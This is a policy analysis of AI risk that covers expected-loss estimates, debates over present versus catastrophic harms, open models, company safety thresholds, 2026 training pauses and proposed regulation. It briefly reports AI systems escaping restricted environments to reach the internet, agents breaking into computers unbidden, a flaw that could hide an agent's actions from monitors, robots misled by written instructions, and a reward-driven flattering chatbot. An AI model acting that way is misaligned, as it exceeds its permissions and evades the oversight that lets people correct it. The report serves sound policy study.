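In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, 22 people who disagreed about AI risk tried to work out why. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Discussion didn't move either group much towards the other. If such a catastrophe killed everyone, the sceptics' figure would mean roughly 125,000 expected deaths a year until 2100, and the concerned group's would mean about 21 million.

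Averaging doesn't solve the problem, because the choice of average alone changes the expected loss more than sixfold. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, while the geometric average, which some forecasters prefer for very unequal probabilities, is about 1.5%.

The sceptics' own figure still gives a very large loss, which is a good reason not to dismiss the risk. But the loss is large mostly because the calculation multiplies a small probability by the world's whole population. People are poor at telling a chance of one in a thousand from one in ten thousand, and confusing the two here changes the result tenfold, as much as confusing 8 million deaths with 80 million.

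Smaller disasters would be more informative because forecasters can find out sooner whether they were right. The median LEAP expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. If such events came much earlier or later than expected, that would be some evidence about the larger ones. The evidence would be imperfect, since some forecasters expect an early disaster to prompt rules that prevent a bigger one.

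### Should expected loss decide?

The main argument for ranking risks by expected loss is that it gives every death the same weight, whether or not it makes the news. Governments also cannot avoid judging a risk's probability by refusing to estimate it, since a government that spends nothing on a risk is already treating it as negligible. However, ranking by expected loss might be the wrong way to set priorities, for several reasons.

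One problem is that expected deaths don't reflect whether people can recover. In the table, a 1% chance of losing 1% of humanity and a 0.01% chance of losing everyone both come to 80,000 deaths a year, but only the first disaster would leave survivors who could learn from it and rebuild. Permanent loss of control is similar to the second, because people couldn't correct the mistake. For similar reasons, Bengio and colleagues argue that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early. Their argument is convincing for cheap preparations such as better testing, but less so for precautions that would themselves be hard to undo, such as giving one company or agency lasting control of the strongest models.

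Counting future generations makes extinction even worse. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is far greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. At today's birth rate, about 130 billion people would be born over the next thousand years, so including them makes extinction roughly 17 times as bad. But there is no obvious reason to stop at a thousand years. Over a million years, the number reaches about 130 trillion, so even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means an expected loss of 130 million lives, more than the 80 million who would die in a disaster certain to kill 1% of people today. Philosophers disagree, however, about whether never existing harms someone. Counting future generations also adds little to the case against a disaster that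 kills 1% of people, because the other 99% can still have descendants.

Uncertainty about the probability of catastrophe might also call for a different decision rule. Some people would prepare for the worst case, but that gives no clear answer when both choices have a terrible worst case. Slowing AI down, for instance, might delay a vaccine that would have stopped a pandemic. A more practical rule is to favour measures that would be worth taking even if the low estimates were right. This works well for cheap measures, but it could leave a society badly prepared if the high estimates were correct.

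A different objection concerns justice. A girl whose classmates pass round a fake nude of her, or a parent whom officials wrongly accuse of fraud, has a claim against particular people and organisations. A company can't cancel that claim by paying for research that might save thousands of strangers. Defenders of comparing harms by expected loss reply that future victims are just as real, and that people tend to help victims they can picture at the expense of those they can't. That is a good reply when a government divides a research budget, but it doesn't settle what a company owes people it has already hurt.

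Finally, the size of a problem doesn't show how much extra effort would achieve. Suppose a programme cuts the chance of the catastrophe by a hundredth, for example from 1% to 0.99%. It saves 800 lives a year on average if the expected loss is 80,000 deaths a year, but only eight if the expected loss is 800. A programme of the same cost that reliably prevents 100 deaths a year from existing systems is worse in the first case and much better in the second. It also has the advantage that people can check whether it worked.

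Neglected problems often have cheap solutions that nobody has tried, and AI safety appears neglected. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that only 1% to 3% of AI publications are about safety. They ask large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, but they also say that nobody knows whether technical work can solve the basic problems in time. This neglect is a good reason to do more safety research, though it is only weak evidence that the research will produce any particular result.

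### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

In June 2023 *Nature* published an editorial titled *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. It argued that talk of AI destroying humanity benefits technology companies and hinders regulation of the harm their products already do. It also complained that such talk lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate, while people who study or suffer from present harms struggle to be heard.

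Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias, and the philosopher Émile Torres go further in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), tracing the project of building artificial general intelligence to a group of related movements, including effective altruism and longtermism, and tracing those in turn to twentieth-century eugenics. In their view, companies use the language of safety and benefit to humanity to avoid answering for systems that hurt marginalised people. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks rather than general intelligence, because engineers can test whether such systems are safe. Their argument about testing doesn't depend on their history of the movements, which is much more disputed.

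Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the distraction claim in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They ran three survey experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms, or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern.

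AI researchers seem to combine the two worries in a similar way. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46% thought the same about a powerful AI with badly set goals. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 10%. Portfolio also cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern.

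This is good evidence against the idea that fear of catastrophe simply drives out other fears. However, someone answering a survey can rate every risk as very worrying, while a regulator with ten investigators, a foundation with a yearly budget or a parliament with time for one AI bill has limited resources to divide among those risks. The *Nature* editorial was mostly about regulation and whom politicians listen to, neither of which depends only on what the public thinks. Reading a few headlines once is also very different from years of news coverage and lobbying.

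Recent events don't settle whether concern about catastrophes takes attention away from present harms. In September 2026, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction, policymakers "from Washington to Sacramento" were working on new rules, according to the Los Angeles Times. The EU ban on "nudification" tools took effect that December, so a heated debate about extinction didn't stop lawmakers from dealing with a present harm, though nobody can say whether they would have acted sooner without it. A better test would be to track grants, regulators' staff and parliamentary time over several years, and check whether work on present harms shrank as work on catastrophes grew.

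Harding and Kirk-Giannini suggest that concern about future catastrophes could distract from present harms even if the public worried about both, because the boundaries of a research field affect who gets funding and whom governments treat as experts. If "AI safety" comes to mean only future catastrophes, a government that sets up a safety panel may unintentionally leave out people who study discrimination or privacy. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want researchers on both kinds of harm to take part in political discussions of AI safety.

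### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions the division between catastrophic risks and present harms. A decisive risk is the familiar kind, in which a very capable AI system causes a sudden disaster such as a takeover. In an accumulative risk, many smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and economic disruption, gradually weaken a society's institutions until a shock that it could once have survived causes a collapse. On this view, some present harms are the early part of a catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment is similar but doesn't require a final shock.

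Accumulative risk is plausible because institutions depend on trust. If voice-cloning fraud becomes common enough, people may stop believing genuine emergency calls, which would make it harder for a government to manage a flood or an epidemic. But societies adapt to new kinds of fraud, and nobody knows how much damage would cause a collapse. Many present harms may not build up. A hiring program that discriminates against older applicants is wrong even if it never weakens an institution, so it would be a mistake to take such harms seriously only because they might lead to something worse.

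Bengio and colleagues reach a similar conclusion on technical grounds. They say that dealing with present and future risks "is not a question of either/or", because the two often share mechanisms and solutions. For example, an incomplete reward led to the ChatGPT update that made the chatbot too flattering, and they fear that the same kind of reward could cause people to lose control of a much more powerful system.

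The overlap is only partial. Grok made sexualised images because users asked for them and xAI let it, so research on hidden goals would not have helped the women in the pictures. Likewise, a law against such images wouldn't help detect an AI system concealing its aims. Bengio and colleagues are right that a society can work on both, but people who control limited budgets still have to decide how much to spend on each.

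### Open models

The choice is especially difficult for open models, whose weights anyone can download, because releasing them affects both present benefits and future dangers. Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI*, argue for releasing models openly but responsibly. Developers can adapt an open model to a language or a field that large companies neglect. Researchers can study its internal workings, which they can't do if they only receive its answers online. A business that runs its own copy doesn't have to worry that the supplier will change or withdraw it. Eiras and colleagues also reviewed 40 language models released between 2019 and 2023 and found that even developers who published the weights often kept the training data and safety tests private.

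Their argument covers only what they call the near and middle term, which they define by technology rather than date. In the middle term, AI is widespread and includes agents, but its abilities have not radically improved. The long term begins with an advance that brings far greater abilities and therefore greater risks. This limit was sensible in 2024, but it means the argument could stop applying without anyone noticing.

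It may already have expired for some models. In 2026, AI agents broke into real organisations' computers without instructions to do so, which seems more than a modest improvement on the systems of 2024. The agents ran on closed models, but open models are only about four months behind. Governments have also begun to treat access to the strongest models as a security matter. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the American government ordered the suspension of all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in June 2026. Anthropic could carry out such an order because it controls the computers the models run on. The order would have achieved very little if people around the world had already downloaded copies.

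Open release is irreversible. If a developer releases a model and then discovers that it helps people make biological weapons, it can't recall the copies, and anyone who has one can retrain it to remove the safeguards. Waiting six months means losing six months of benefits, but the developer can still release the model afterwards. This favours a delay for testing, though not a permanent ban, because the benefits that people lose by waiting are also real.

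However, open models also have present harms and future benefits. Offenders already make child sexual abuse material by running open image models on their own computers, where no company can see or block their requests. But keeping models closed doesn't prevent abuse, as the Grok case showed. Open models also reduce one of the future dangers, that a few companies or governments will gain too much power.

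The case for open release remains strong for most models, especially small ones that help people whom large companies serve badly. It is much weaker for a model that can break into well-defended computers or give serious help with a biological weapon. Most of the catastrophic risk comes from a few such abilities, so developers could test for those and release most other models without much delay.

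## Which safeguards exist, and which risks do they cover?

Testing a model for dangerous abilities protects people only if someone is required to act on the results, and for most of the risks described so far, no one is. Laws cover the reporting of some incidents and the ordinary dangers of machinery. AI companies have set their own limits on automated research and can change those limits. Most measures against a robot coup, a collapse in wages or an intelligence explosion are still proposals.

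### Company thresholds for automated research

The leading AI companies publish policies that list dangerous abilities and the safeguards each would require. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, AI self-improvement reaches the "High" level when a model helps every researcher as much as a good mid-career engineer would. It reaches "Critical" when a model can work as a superhuman research scientist, or when AI progress runs at about five times its 2024 pace for several months. OpenAI promised to halt development at the Critical level until it had worked out adequate safeguards.

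Anthropic's threshold is progress at twice the pace from before AI contributed much to the research. A company whose research had sped up threefold would have crossed that threshold but still be well short of OpenAI's "Critical" level.

Crossing a threshold doesn't necessarily stop development. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped an earlier pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, because it no longer wanted to stop if rivals were close behind. OpenAI began rewriting its own framework in August (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A rewrite can make a policy stricter, but the policy is a weak commitment if the company can change its limits shortly before reaching them.

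The only "Critical" rating so far is for hacking, not self-improvement. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that GPT-6 Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model with stronger safeguards.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026. In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, it stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also mentions early evidence about Astra's hacking ability. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company moved resources to safety work.

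Constantin estimates the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. This is large but bearable, because a company whose computing power grows 3.3-fold a year, as the world's AI capacity does, would make it up in about eight weeks.

The second pause came after a research model used a configuration error in September to get limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying the agents escaped their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

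The eleven-day pause was long enough to find and fix real weaknesses, which is a good argument for pausing. But OpenAI alone decided when the work was done. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found more weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

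Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new leading models by six weeks and said no security incident had prompted the decision, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). All these pauses were voluntary, and each was shorter than a large training run, which can take three months or more.

### What outsiders are allowed to see

Chan and colleagues set out three priorities for governments, the first of which is to find out what is happening inside AI companies. They suggest that companies report how much of their research is done by AI, how fast their models are improving, and any incidents involving internal systems. To estimate the returns to research, outsiders would also need to know how a company divides its spending between staff, computing for experiments and computing for AI researchers. Anthropic publishes some of its figures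 and has encouraged rivals to do the same, according to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026).

Some reporting is already compulsory. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large developers to publish their safety policies and to report critical incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. They must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. In the EU, developers of the most powerful models have had legal duties since August 2025, which they can meet by following a voluntary code of practice. Chan and colleagues think these rules either don't adequately cover the use of AI in research or don't specify what companies should measure.

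Outside evaluators who work inside a company could see much more than its reports contain. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to having such evaluators, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Chan and colleagues compare the idea to the American nuclear regulator, whose inspectors work permanently at power stations. Those inspectors are government employees with a legal right to be there, whereas METR's researchers were at Anthropic by agreement, and the company redacted much of the evidence before they published.

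Six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on 29 September that involves outside checks. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by that date. As in finance, the companies choose and pay their auditors, but the accord has no equivalent of the laws that punish financial auditors for approving false accounts.

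### Ways to slow or steer the research

Chan and colleagues' second priority is to develop ways to slow or steer an intelligence explosion before one starts. A government could require a company to prove that it has good monitoring before it expands its automated research, or limit how much a model's abilities may increase in a given period. It could agree in advance with data-centre operators on how to pause particular research jobs without shutting down everything else. It could also require companies to run the riskiest tests on computers with no outside connection.

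OpenAI made a similar proposal on 30 November, a few hours after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put forward legislation on the pace of AI development. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how far AI may surpass people, and for developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each of a series of thresholds. The limits could rise as safety methods improve.

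Deciding what to measure is difficult. OpenAI prefers perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely ones, so lower is better. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the numbers are hard to compare between companies and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Missing those gains is a serious weakness, because a company could stay within a perplexity limit while its models kept improving through post-training. The proposal also does not specify who would enforce the limits.

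Chan and colleagues recommend developing ways to verify agreements, which could help a country that slows AI development check that its rivals have done the same. They also recommend sharing information about incidents and running war games. They want governments to encourage safety research and neglected medical uses of AI through prizes, tax incentives and access to computing.

Their third priority is for governments to prepare by writing emergency plans for mass unemployment or a loss of control, stockpiling better defences against biological attack, and learning to use AI themselves to respond faster. Most of this would be useful even if AI progress never sped up, so it is the easiest of the three priorities to defend.

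### Rules for robots and other machines

More laws already apply to physical machines than to AI research. The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to replace older rules on 20 January 2027, covers emergency stops, materials, safety testing and machines whose behaviour changes as they learn. Perlo and colleagues quote a requirement that a machine must not "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space". This rule works for a welding arm but is hard to apply to a humanoid robot marketed as able to do any household job.

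The EU AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, but a law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. A factory robot sold in 2027 will therefore have to meet the machinery rules but not these duties.

The most developed rules in the United States and Britain are for self-driving cars and drones. American drones must broadcast their identity and position. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes an authorised company, usually the manufacturer or the fleet operator, legally responsible while a car drives itself. Perlo and colleagues think governments could use the same idea for other robots. At present, if one company makes a robot and another supplies a new AI model for it, a court may have trouble deciding which should pay for an injury.

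The paper finds several other gaps in the law of all three places. None has a suitable process for certifying a robot that can move freely between homes, schools and shops, and it isn't clear which regulator would certify one. Few reliable safety tests exist. The rules don't specify who should monitor a robot after its sale, or whether robots may build other robots. The paper also describes two EU rules on keeping safety records as contradictory, since one requires a year and the other at least six months, but a company that keeps its records for a year complies with both.

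Existing standards also focus on collisions. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, three robotics researchers who are founding a safety laboratory, give the example of a robot that hands a knife to a toddler. The robot moves slowly and hits nobody, so a limit on force or speed wouldn't prevent the injury. They also say that engineers don't yet have good technical means of meeting the AI Act's requirements for monitoring and human oversight of such machines.

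### RAND's proposals

Vermeer and colleagues recommend making robots safe from the start, securing them against hackers, and banning the worst combinations of abilities. They prefer specialised robots to general ones and want manufacturers to justify each ability they add. A floor-cleaning robot, for example, doesn't need a computer powerful enough to run a leading AI model.

One set of sample rules for humanoid robots would allow software updates only through a cable at authorised charging stations. Humanoids have short battery lives and would charge often, so this need not delay urgent software fixes by much. Another rule would ban wireless signals except from authorised controllers. Neither rule would stop every hijacking, because robots can also be misled through their cameras. Alt and colleagues describe experiments in which written instructions on posters and bags did this.

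The two groups also identify a tradeoff in emergency shutdowns. A radio channel to every robot lets an operator stop a dangerous fleet quickly, but a hacker who breaks into that channel can reach the whole fleet too. Without one, somebody might have to visit thousands of homes and warehouses to switch the robots off. A channel that could only stop robots, not give them new instructions, would be a reasonable compromise, though an attacker could still use it to shut down a hospital's robots.

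Vermeer and colleagues would ban weapons on civilian robots. They would also ban fully automated production and delivery of hazardous materials where the benefits don't justify the risk. Their sample policies also include a ban on artificial general intelligence in the systems that control mobile robots. That ban might prohibit the most useful robots, and it would be hard to enforce because a manufacturer could meet its wording while defeating its purpose. The case for banning armed civilian robots is much stronger, because few people would lose anything useful.

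### Income, ownership and state power

Laws to protect workers from automation are modest. American employers with at least 100 workers must usually give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, and British workers can claim redundancy pay after two years in a job. Perlo and colleagues call for governments to prepare targeted taxes and either a basic income or "universal basic compute", which would guarantee everyone access to AI. They say these ideas are still sparse and abstract. If payments go only to people who lost their jobs to robots, officials also need a way to identify them.

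A basic income avoids that problem but costs far more. Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would take about $3.2 trillion a year, or roughly a tenth of GDP. At the 18% annual growth in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, the economy would grow by that much in about seven months. At today's growth rates, that would take years, so the policy is much easier to afford if growth speeds up than if jobs disappear without faster growth.

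Shared ownership would give people a share of the income from the machines instead of a payment that depends on each year's budget. Alaska has done this with oil since 1982, and its public fund paid each eligible resident $1,000 in 2025. Replacing wages would take a much bigger fund. To pay $1,000 a month to every American adult from a 4% return, a fund would need about $80 trillion, more than all American listed companies were worth at the end of 2025. A government could start with a small stake in AI companies and let it grow, but it would have to buy the stake before most of the gains in value occur.

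Such a stake could also give a government more power over its citizens, so limits on how the state uses AI are important too. The EU AI Act restricts police use of live facial recognition in public and bans building face databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet. But it exempts military and national security uses, including the systems that would matter most in a coup.

Chan and colleagues suggest requiring government AI systems to follow the law and publishing the instructions that govern their behaviour. They also want legislatures, courts and civil society to have AI tools for detecting and challenging abuse. These are proposals rather than existing safeguards. The requirement to follow the law would be hard to apply in a crisis, when people disagree about which orders are legal. Published instructions would at least let a court see in advance whose interpretation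 of the law an army's robots would follow.

### Costs and objections

Slowing AI down delays its benefits. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If automated cars could eventually prevent half of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to about 20,000 more deaths. This is a stronger reason to approve well-tested systems quickly than to rush untested ones.

Voluntary pauses also give an advantage to developers that don't join them. OpenAI, which has an interest in making this argument, says its September pause had "a real competitive cost" and that it didn't know whether other companies were following comparable standards. A rule that applies to every leading developer would remove much of this advantage within one country, though not between countries.

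Leading companies could shape the rules to suit themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order on reviewing leading models that President Trump signed in June 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Their support doesn't prove that the order favours them, but a large company can afford lawyers and audits that a small one can't. Chan and colleagues would reduce this danger by applying the strictest rules only to companies whose AI is at or near the frontier of research ability. California already exempts developers with annual revenue of $500 million or less from its heaviest duties.

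Governments could misuse the same powers. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed controls could let a government slow research at every company except a favoured one. A power to pause research in data centres would therefore need published criteria and quick access to a court. These protections might be too slow in an emergency, so the law could let a government order a brief pause immediately but require a judge's approval to extend it.

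### Safeguards that serve more than one purpose

Some measures would help with both present harms and catastrophes, though often less than their supporters hope.

| Safeguard | Status in December 2026 | Present harms | Economic disruption | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Law in some places, mostly for grave cases | Helps if it covers ordinary harm | Little effect | Gives early warning |
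| Liability | Law for products, unclear for autonomous robots | Compensates victims | Little effect | Weak, because damages could exceed a company's worth |
| Outside audits | Mostly voluntary at AI companies | Can find bias and unsafe behaviour | Can measure automation | Can find hidden flaws |
| Secure updates | Partly law, with more EU rules due in 2027 | Repair known faults | Little effect | Make mass hijacking harder |
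| Limits on pace | Proposed or voluntary | Little effect | Give workers time to adjust | Give time for testing |
| Income support and shared ownership | General welfare exists, AI schemes are proposals | Help people who have lost work | Main protection | Slow the loss of influence |
| Limits on state use | Partly law in the EU, with military exemptions | Reduce wrongful surveillance | Little effect | Make a coup harder |

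Incident reporting could cover both catastrophic risks and present harms, but California's reporting law focuses on catastrophic risks. The critical incidents it covers include a loss of control that injures someone and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The many sexualised images Grok generated would probably not count. A broader system would need separate categories for different harms, to avoid the confusion that arose over AI in American child abuse reports.

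Other laws deal only with present harms. Illinois has barred companies from offering AI therapy since August 2025, and since January 2026 it has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate.

The EU is strengthening liability for defective products. New rules for products sold from 9 December 2026 make clear that software counts as a product, so a person injured by a defective AI system can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Liability also gives companies a reason to prevent harm, but a weaker one for the largest disasters, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Compulsory insurance would help only up to the amount insurers were willing to cover.

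An audit can serve several purposes only if the auditors have the right skills. Someone who can tell whether a hiring program treats older applicants fairly may not know how to find a hidden loyalty in a model. Secure updates need less adaptation, because the same fix can stop both a thief unlocking one robot and an army hijacking a million. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of most connected products to provide security updates from December 2027. But attackers can also target the update system, so manufacturers should test each update on a small number of machines before sending it to the rest.
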